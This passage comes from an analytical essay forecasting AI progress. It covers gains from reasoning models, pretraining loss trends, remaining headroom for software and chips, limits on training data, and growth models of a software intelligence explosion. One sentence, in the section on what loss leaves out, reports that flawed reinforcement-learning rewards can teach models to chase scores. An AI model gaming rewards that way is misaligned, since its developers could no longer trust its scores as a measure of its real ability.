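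| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 135.2, 136.2 | 1.0 | 1.2×–1.3× |

These figures are partly circular, because the 14 points a year used in the conversion already include gains from reasoning. The DeepSeek gap probably understates the effect of reasoning, since DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1. Still, the comparison supports a several-fold gain on a broad set of tests, with 10× towards the upper end for most developers.

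Newer pairs are scarce because nearly all frontier models now reason. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, and their scores are 5.7 points apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 15 points above GPT-5.5 Instant, but the two may differ in more than reasoning.

Reasoning helps with some tasks much more than others. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked. Reasoning helped a great deal with competition mathematics, but little with guessing a photograph's location or with one test of creative writing. Developers can check a mathematical answer automatically and reward it, which they can't easily do with a short story. Most benchmarks have checkable answers too, so a benchmark average probably overstates how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

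### Better training or longer thinking?

Reasoning models also cost more to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its extended-thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Some of the gain people credit to a better training method therefore comes from using more compute on every answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. With extended thinking off, the model had about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and longer thinking added the rest. If the total gain is 10×, each half is about 3.2×. But the split depends on how long the model is allowed to think, and even with extended thinking off, the model wrote more than its predecessor did, so the estimated share from training may be too high. The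 estimate also relies on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added.

The split matters because a gain from longer thinking requires extra compute for every answer, and developers can't keep making answers ten times longer. If most recent gains came from longer thinking, progress would soon slow down. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of them probably came from elsewhere. A reader of that essay suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. The cost of reaching a fixed score has kept falling steeply, even with long reasoning included, which is some evidence for Redwood's view. A lab could measure the split properly by testing one model before and after reinforcement learning with the same token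 limit.

Cheap ways to improve a model after pre-training existed before 2024. Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in 2023, including better prompts, tool use and extra training on selected examples. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the benchmarks they suited, and some more than twentyfold. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Ho and Berg judge the gain from reasoning to be about as large as many of these. Reasoning stands out because it helps on most benchmarks, while the older techniques often helped on only a few, and a broad index moves only when many tests improve together.

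### How a jump can come about

One way an improvement can produce a jump is if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a method had no advantage at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage then grew as fast as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. If the trend lines stayed straight, that advantage would reach nearly 50× at 10^26 FLOP, or 15 to 22 points on the index.

A lab that adopted such a method early, however, would see gradual gains rather than a jump. If each generation of models used ten times the compute of the last, the method would add only 2 to 4 points per generation, and the trend would look a little steeper. The full 15 to 22 points would arrive at once only if a lab had overlooked the method and then switched to it in a very large training run. Nobody outside the labs has documented such a case at the frontier.

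Other methods, such as reinforcement learning, become effective only once the underlying model is good enough. In 100 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries has a 1% chance of producing a success to reward, while a model that solves it once in 20 tries has a 99% chance. Jakub Pachocki's account of OpenAI's history fits this pattern. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the company's first model to make good use of written-out reasoning, which prompted researchers to train for it directly.

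Pachocki describes a similar jump in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which. Mowshowitz accepts this account but points out that other things were improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the breakthrough. Even if it did, a threshold is of little use for forecasting if people can identify it only after passing it.

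The most common way to get a jump is to release several gains together. Ten 1.2× improvements in one model would add 7 to 10 points, and OpenAI's pre-training in 2026 looks like an example. METR researchers fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

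The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that familiar kinds of progress can explain this. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only in smaller part to automation. If this explanation is right, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements, so forecasters shouldn't extend the steeper line for years.

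### What loss leaves out

The ECI record stayed close to its earlier trend through the summer of 2026, although a sevenfold acceleration in loss should have produced a large jump in capability. Before that, capability had risen without a matching improvement in loss. OpenAI's pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the much larger GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz notes that most of the company's progress in those years therefore came from post-training.

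Kaplan makes the same point with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. This 10-point rise took a little over eight months and is equivalent to a gain of roughly 6× to 14×.

Kaplan was replying to Pachocki's proposal that labs agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable. Developers could also game the measure, or respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach models to chase scores. Pachocki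 concedes that reasoning raises capability sharply without lowering loss, and values the measure mainly as a sign that new abilities may be coming.

METR researchers have offered a hypothesis for why loss broke from its trend in 2026 when the ECI did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, they think models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. If the benefit of longer reasoning grew quickly up to 2025 and more slowly afterwards, faster progress in pre-training could have made up for the slowdown and kept the overall pace about the same. Part of the break in loss may also be an artefact, since OpenAI measured it on a small amount of text from its own code.

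### A jump or a steeper trend?

Whether Anthropic's progress looks like a single jump or a faster pace can depend on whether unreleased models are counted. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that its capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3× to 3×. The unreleased models METR included don't fit the view that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and no change in pace otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for that view from the public models alone.

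In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well, so a jump remains possible. METR's single steeper line rises by 29 points a year, so the two readings soon lead to different forecasts. Scores from a few more models should show which is right, and Anthropic will have those scores before anyone else.

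### Rare large steps and smooth averages

Very large jumps in technology have happened, though not often. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reported on 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). Ten events each put some measure more than 100 years ahead of its previous trend. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it. AI Impacts looked for likely jumps, so the share of technologies in general with jumps this large must be lower.

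Whether a jump appears also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Likewise, reasoning models were far ahead of the trend in competition mathematics but unremarkable at identifying where photographs were taken. o1's lead of a year or two on the broad index was tiny compared with the historical cases, although a year is a long time in a field where the record rises this fast.

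People who expect smooth progress can point to averaging. A frontier model combines many separate improvements, so a breakthrough in one area moves its total score only a little. The ECI also combines tests of different difficulty, so models start to make progress on a harder test as they approach full marks on an easier one. Since 2023, only o1 has clearly scored outside the range of the trend before it, and it raised the ECI record by less than 10 points.

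A smooth line may still depend on occasional large steps. Without reasoning models, the record might have kept rising by 6 points a year. The line rises by 14 points a year largely because researchers found a method that the earlier trend gave no reason to expect, and extending it assumes that they will keep finding such methods in time. This seems to me the stronger argument about what causes progress, but the smooth average is still the better guide to next year's score. One clear jump in less than four years is too little to estimate how often jumps occur, but it suggests that a forecast for the broad index should allow for a new method worth about a year of progress. A forecast for a single ability, such as proving theorems or finding security flaws, should allow for considerably more.

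## How much room for improvement remains

The capability index will keep rising at its recent pace only if researchers keep finding better methods, so it matters how many are left to find. People who say AI is close to its limits and people who say it has barely started often have different limits in mind. One limit is the most that developers can get from today's methods, which combine the Transformer with reinforcement learning. The best possible learning algorithm could reach a much higher limit on today's chips. The physical limit is higher still, because chips can improve and companies can build more of them. Separately, the supply of training data could hold progress well below all three limits.

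### Is the Transformer nearly exhausted?

Gundlach and colleagues give the main reason to expect little more from refining the Transformer. Most of the changes they reviewed improved efficiency by less than 1.5×, though a handful roughly doubled it. For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency by only about 20×, less than the 32× gain from Moore's law. They suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures, which have been rare.

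Small gains aren't necessarily shrinking, though. In the first eight months of the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants mostly added methods that researchers already knew. Progress then slowed sharply, but the later pace was still equivalent to about 1.8× a year, on a model that did not get bigger.

Gundlach and colleagues' study also stops in 2023. Since then, developers have adopted better mixture-of-experts designs, the Muon optimizer and more compact forms of attention. They have also added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Forethought thinks probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Patel and Han credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the last two years. So a big new method mattered more than small refinements, as Gundlach and colleagues' results would suggest, but it was a new way of training ordinary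 Transformers rather than a new architecture.

Larger models may also make new methods useful. Forethought loosely compares this to the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can. Organising 10,000 people well probably also brings more benefit than organising ten, and the same could be true of teams of AI models.

Some observers think scaling is failing. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (November 2026) says that Stanford University's long-running study of AI found scaling was hitting limits. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) separates several meanings of that claim. Scaling laws could stop holding, but Epoch AI found little public evidence of this. Larger models could disappoint on practical tests even while the laws hold, but GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a science test where a tenfold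 increase in compute had typically added 14%. Epoch AI accepts only the mildest version, that each further step is harder because it takes more money, power, chips and data. The record scores of November 2026 also make it hard to argue that current methods have stopped working.

The labs could settle much of this question with their own records. If a lab published its compute multipliers with dates, each measured against the best recipe of the time and at the same scale, outsiders could see whether a 1.2× gain has become harder to find.

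### How much less data people need

Even if today's methods can't be improved much further, human learning suggests that better ones are possible. People are far more sample-efficient than AI models, meaning they need far less data to master a task. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole* (since retitled *The data black hole at the center of AI*), put the gap at close to a million-fold. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words over 18 years of 16-hour days. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

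A ratio of a million is the top of the range, since it requires a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), which is about 180,000 times the human figure of 200 million. The human figure may be too low. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words for an average college-aged person, which would cut the ratio to roughly 80,000 after converting words to tokens. A gap of about 100,000 is therefore easier to defend than a million. Even that comparison is rough, because people hear words in a setting that helps explain them, while a language model receives only the text.

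People also learn other skills from far less data than AI systems do. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that the teenager has needed 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo's and Tesla's cars, even if all 16 earlier years of life count as training. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of the video game StarCraft II, which a person can learn to play competitively in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself.

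One objection is that evolution did the human equivalent of pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store a trained network, because it holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards.

But a small genome could still carry very useful assumptions about the world. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such assumptions explain much of people's apparent advantage, because someone who already understands objects, space and other people has much less to learn about driving. Commenters on the essay cite a study in which researchers gave a program basic concepts of objects, physics and goals, and it learned simple video games nearly as efficiently as people do. The result shows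 how valuable the assumptions are, but the program wasn't a neural network, so the study doesn't show how to build them into today's models.

Evolution also doesn't explain why models need so much data after pre-training. Patel points out that an educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors, while labs pay hundreds of experts to help teach a model a single skill. The model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice problem, where a student might make one or two.

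Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound. Patel estimates that including sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would shrink the gap with Qwen 3 to a factor of several hundred to several thousand. However, people born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent. Steven Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on the *Dissolving* essay, estimating that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. This answers the objection well for language and reasoning, but less well for driving.

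The gap might also exist because models are too small. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, while Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token, but the scaling law limits how much this can help. In the formula from the first section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, an infinitely large model has no error from the A/N^α term, so it can reach the same loss with less data. If the original model had the best balance of size and data for its compute, the amount of data falls by a factor of

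(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With DeepMind's estimates of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the formula gives a saving of about 8.5×, close to Patel's factor of ten. The saving is larger for models that developers have deliberately kept small and trained on extra text, reaching about 200× at 100 times the usual number of tokens per parameter. That would close a substantial part of the 100,000× gap, but not all of it, and it would require an infinitely large model.

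Models also learn much more than any one person does. Some of Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens taught it languages and professions that a typical adult knows nothing about, so dividing its token count by a person's exaggerates how inefficiently it learns each subject. Patel accepts that this breadth has great commercial value. A company can train a model very inefficiently and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions. But breadth doesn't explain why models need more data than people to learn a single skill such as driving.

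Learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less compute. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, most ways of closing the gap, such as much larger models or practice in an imagined world, would probably use more compute than frontier models do now. Byrnes expects the opposite, and has guessed that "one consumer gaming GPU" could train a human-level AI from scratch. The data gap shows that much better learning is possible, but it can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain because people disagree so widely about how much compute that learning would take.

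### From the brain to the limits of physics

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought estimate that better software alone could raise effective compute on today's chips by about 13 orders of magnitude (*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, 2025).

One estimate compares the compute in a human lifetime of learning with the compute needed to train GPT-6. It puts the lifetime at 10^24 FLOP, or about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years. It puts GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, an assumption made in February 2025 by continuing the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, an algorithm as good as the brain's would need 10^5 times less compute, so at least that much improvement remains.

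They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than the brain does. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they learn from could be better. Brains must also satisfy biological constraints, and evolution found their design by blind search. The large differences between people suggest further room. Adding the two steps gives 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

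The step beyond the brain has the least support. The brain shows that its own level of efficiency is achievable, but no known general learner is 10,000 times more efficient, let alone a trillion times. The range for this step alone spans a factor of 100 million. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a similar range, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the point when AI can automate AI research, which by the paper's own account involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

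The comparison with the brain has problems too. Jared Kaplan's upper bound for most of 2026's Claude models is 10^26 FLOP. Using that figure instead of the assumed 10^29 reduces the distance to the brain from five orders of magnitude to two, and the total becomes 6 to 14 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that brain-based estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI vary widely. So 10^13 is best treated as evidence that the limit for software is probably far away, rather than as a measurement of that limit.

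Improvements in chips would add to these gains. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an Epoch AI estimate that current chip technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, while *AI in 2030* puts the remaining improvement at 50× or more. The next limit comes from Landauer's principle, under which erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. One joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. At ten erasures per operation, that is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, roughly six orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10^13. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

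Companies could also run many more chips. AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when the note appeared, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose this share could rise a hundredfold. They estimate that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these two increases would allow about five more orders of magnitude of growth, and capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine.

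The total room for improvement is about 19 orders of magnitude from software and chips, 24 if energy captured on Earth is included, and 33 with all the sun's energy. These estimates come from a self-described rough research note that deliberately ignores regulation and other human constraints. The software and chip figures are the relevant ones for the next few years.

### The stock of text

All of this assumes that developers can get the data they need. Better data produced a large share of past gains, but many of the improvements came from filtering a limited supply of text. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and describe better filtering as "consumption of a finite stock".

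Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion web pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, and adds 3 to 5 billion pages a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). At that rate, it grows 12% to 20% a year. Epoch AI found that the training datasets of frontier language models were growing 2.7-fold a year.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of when developers will run out of public human-written text for training. It estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This counts only text good enough for training and allows for repeated training on the same text. The paper gives an 80% chance that developers will use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article from October, still cites those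 years.

As a rough check, Qwen 3's 2025 dataset of 36 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in 2027 if it grew 2.7-fold a year. The date also depends on how developers train. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to last until about 2028 if developers balance model size and data to make the best use of training compute. It could have run out by 2025 if they train smaller models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text. Patel and Han say that some frontier models use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as that balance requires, so a few labs may already have used most of what is available, though only the labs know how much of their training data people wrote.

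Better methods have extended the stock of training text before. In 2022 the same researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the stock about fivefold, because carefully filtered web pages proved at least as useful as books and scientific papers. Training models on the same text several times multiplied the effective stock by another two to five.

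Access to training data can also shrink. *Common Corpus* describes growing legal challenges and technical blocks by rights holders. Some languages also have much less text than others. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

Progress would continue for a while after the text ran out. Developers could train larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could provide the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before the benefit levels off. Images, video and audio might expand the public supply of training data tenfold or more, though Epoch AI is unsure how much they would improve the abilities that developers care about.

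Text written by AI models could add more training data. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, so a year's output would match Qwen 3's training set in size. Epoch AI cites an estimate that, for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, tens of millions of human-written tokens, in the form of problems with checkable answers, led to trillions of generated tokens for reinforcement learning.

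Checking synthetic text is important because errors can build up from one generation of models to the next when developers repeatedly train on unfiltered AI output. These errors are harder to filter out in fields other than mathematics and programming. Patel and Han suggest measuring how much synthetic text helps by taking a small, high-quality collection and comparing training on synthetic variations of it with training on the original several times. A frontier lab has probably run a similar experiment already, and its results would be better evidence about the data limit than another count of web pages.

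Training environments, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding, are another source, and building them takes scarce expertise. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for frontier labs. Some of its work needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He adds that trying to build environments too quickly just produces "slop".

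A shortage of text therefore seems likely to slow progress unevenly. Models can generate much of the training data for mathematics and programming, while skills that only human experts can judge will depend more on how much data those experts have time to produce. A more sample-efficient algorithm would ease the shortage in every field. If models needed 100 times less data, the 300 trillion tokens would be as useful for training as 30 quadrillion are now.

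### Why ample room doesn't mean fast progress

If algorithms improve by a steady factor of g each year, using up the remaining headroom, H, takes log H / log g years. A thousandfold improvement takes three years at 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess for recent software progress, and about 17 years at 1.5× a year, slightly below the rate Patel and Han measured in small models.

| Room for improvement | At 1.5× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
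|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 17 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 10^5 (from the assumed GPT-6 to the brain) | 28 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 10^13 (Forethought's midpoint for software) | 74 years | 27 years | 13 years |

Forecasters can easily confuse the growth rate of effective compute with that of software alone. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* equates its 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of remaining improvement with 6 to 16 years of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. But part of that growth comes from companies building larger clusters. If software alone improves 3× a year, the same improvement would take 13 to 34 years.

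A steady rate is also a generous assumption, since researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose the first tenfold gain takes one year and each one after that takes 20% longer than the last. Three tenfold gains then take 3.6 years instead of 3, but 13 take 48 years instead of 13.

The distance to the limit therefore matters little for the next few years. Even at a steady 10× a year, software would improve by only five orders of magnitude by the end of 2031, which is less than Forethought's lowest estimate of that distance. Until then, progress depends mostly on how quickly researchers or their AI systems find improvements.

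## Whether the rate of discovery can itself accelerate

If AI systems do the research, each software improvement could help them find the next one sooner, because more efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. Forecasters call the extreme version of this loop a software intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress without additional chips. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so automation could bring a burst of progress that then slows.

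### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a simple growth model for this kind of question:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · E^λ

S is the accumulated efficiency gain in software, and E is research effort. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. λ measures how much having more researchers work at the same time helps, and is usually below 1 because they duplicate some of each other's work. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, E^λ / S^β.

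With human researchers, a lab has to keep adding effort to stop the growth rate from falling. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from farming to semiconductors have followed this pattern. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to S, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it increases over time only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to software research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

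For example, suppose β is 1. If r is 1.4, doubling S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or 1.32, and the next doubling takes 24% less time. If r is 0.7, doubling S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81, and the next doubling takes 23% longer.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) take 3.9 years when r is 1.4 and 30 years when it is 0.7. In the faster case, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after 4.1 years, but real software would reach its limits first.

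The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is still 1.4, but each doubling takes only 13% less time than the last.

### Estimates of r

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithm of software's annual growth factor divided by the logarithm of research effort's. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier labs grew 2× to 3× a year and the supply of AI chips grew 3.3×. If total effort tripled each year, software progress of 3× a year implies an r of 1.0, and Anson Ho's best guess of 10× implies 2.1. A rate of 2.5×, which Cunningham and colleagues attribute to the LSTM and Transformer experiments at frontier scale, implies 0.83. All the uncertainty about the speed of software progress therefore carries over to r.

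Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI's February 2026 essay. Ho notes there that these estimates rely on the older figure of 3× a year, and that using 10× would raise them several-fold. In the simple calculation above, the same change roughly doubles r.

The model also assumes that better software helps only by making AI researchers cheaper to run, although newer models are also more capable. Cunningham and colleagues instead examine how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining only if the gain is at least 15% per point. They roughly estimate the gain since the launch of coding agents at 9% per point, based on how much engineers report that AI helps them. If the index rises 14 points in a year, a 9% gain per point would make research 3.3 times as productive,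 while a 15% gain would make it seven times as productive. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback from better AI to faster research seems to be getting stronger.

### Ideas need experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI systems produce ideas faster than a lab can test them, running more of those systems adds little. Tadepalli's simulations often showed accelerating progress when efficiency improved quickly, but they model only whether AI can replace human thinking in research. Tadepalli leaves the supply of compute for experiments to later work.

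Many important ideas have taken little compute to test. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of MIRI catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. Training all the models in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same calculations more efficiently. Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips.

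However, excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and a lab with a fixed number of chips could run fewer such experiments every year. Barnett suggests that researchers used more compute partly because they had more, and that they could probably use less if they had to.

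Barnett's totals also leave out failed ideas and most of the later tests of whether a method still works in larger models. The results show that good ideas can start on modest hardware, but they don't show that a frontier lab could adopt them without much larger experiments.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

A shortage of experiments would matter less if better thinking could make up for it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure how far it can with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can compensate for scarce compute by choosing experiments more carefully, and progress accelerates whenever r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits progress no matter how many researchers a lab has. An explosion would then require improvements to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill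 and Wu find fairly implausible. Under that condition, human researchers alone could produce an explosion.

In the case in between, where σ is exactly 1, r is multiplied by the share that thinking contributes to research. If thinking and experiments contribute equally, an r of 1.4 falls to 0.7, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used much more of it per employee. This implies a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and compute good substitutes.

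They then repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, defined as its research compute divided by the compute needed to train its frontier models. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra frontier experiments.

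The data are insufficient to show which estimate is closer to the truth. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

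Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't change σ if the ratio had stayed constant over time, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

The second approach seems closer to how labs work, since many methods that look good in small tests fail in large ones. AI researchers could ease this problem by getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run were reliable enough, a lab could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Labs could show how realistic this is by publishing how often their small tests correctly predicted the results of larger ones.

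### Training runs that stop growing

A fixed stock of chips would also limit the size of training runs. Many past gains came from methods that became more valuable as runs grew, so historical estimates of r count some progress from scale as progress from research. In its September 2026 essay on data, Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might have been half as fast with constant training compute. That would halve r, which Forethought says could plausibly prevent an explosion.

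Ho's two main corrections to the older estimates therefore nearly cancel. Raising software progress from 3× to 10× a year increases r from 1.0 to 2.1 in the simple calculation, but halving r to allow for scale brings it back to about 1.05. Ho considers an explosion less likely than before, though still possible, and gives roughly a 15% chance that software could improve by five orders of magnitude in one year after AI research is automated. The limit on scale would matter less if progress came mainly from better data, such as new environments for reinforcement learning.

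Scale could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought points out that an explosion starting after training runs reach 10^32 FLOP could use methods that don't work at 10^27. This is hard to test before anyone trains at that scale, so it is a reason for more uncertainty about r rather than a higher estimate.

### Limits on working in parallel

The standard model allows for duplicated work, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). His example is a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because each round of improvements builds on tests of the last. AI research has similar delays, since each step of a training run depends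 on the one before. A lab with more chips can do more runs at once, but it can't finish each one much sooner without faster chips or other new technology.

At any moment, a lab can use only so many researchers productively, and better tools for dividing and coordinating the work raise that limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than software improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation could speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, even when r is above 1.

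AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. A frontier lab could run this experiment now. Finding the point at which extra agents stop helping would be more informative than another estimate of r from historical data.

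### Running out of human data

Data could become another bottleneck, because much of what AI systems know about AI research comes from people. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and code examples. If AI systems invented a replacement, they would have no such material to learn from, and might be worse at research with it than with the Transformer. They could write their own examples, but Forethought expects this to take considerable effort as long as models need far more data than people do to learn something.

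Improving data quality may get harder too. Labs can currently pay experts to demonstrate skills or build practice tasks from human-written software. Once AI is better than those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. This is possible, since setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but it will probably be slower than learning from people.

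Forethought argues that these problems would delay an explosion but not stop progress from accelerating. Even if every step takes 50% longer, each can still be shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

The argument depends on the delay staying roughly constant. With r = 1.4 and β = 1, a delay that grew by a third with each doubling of software would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect the delay to stay roughly constant, but nobody has measured it.

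### How good are AI researchers?

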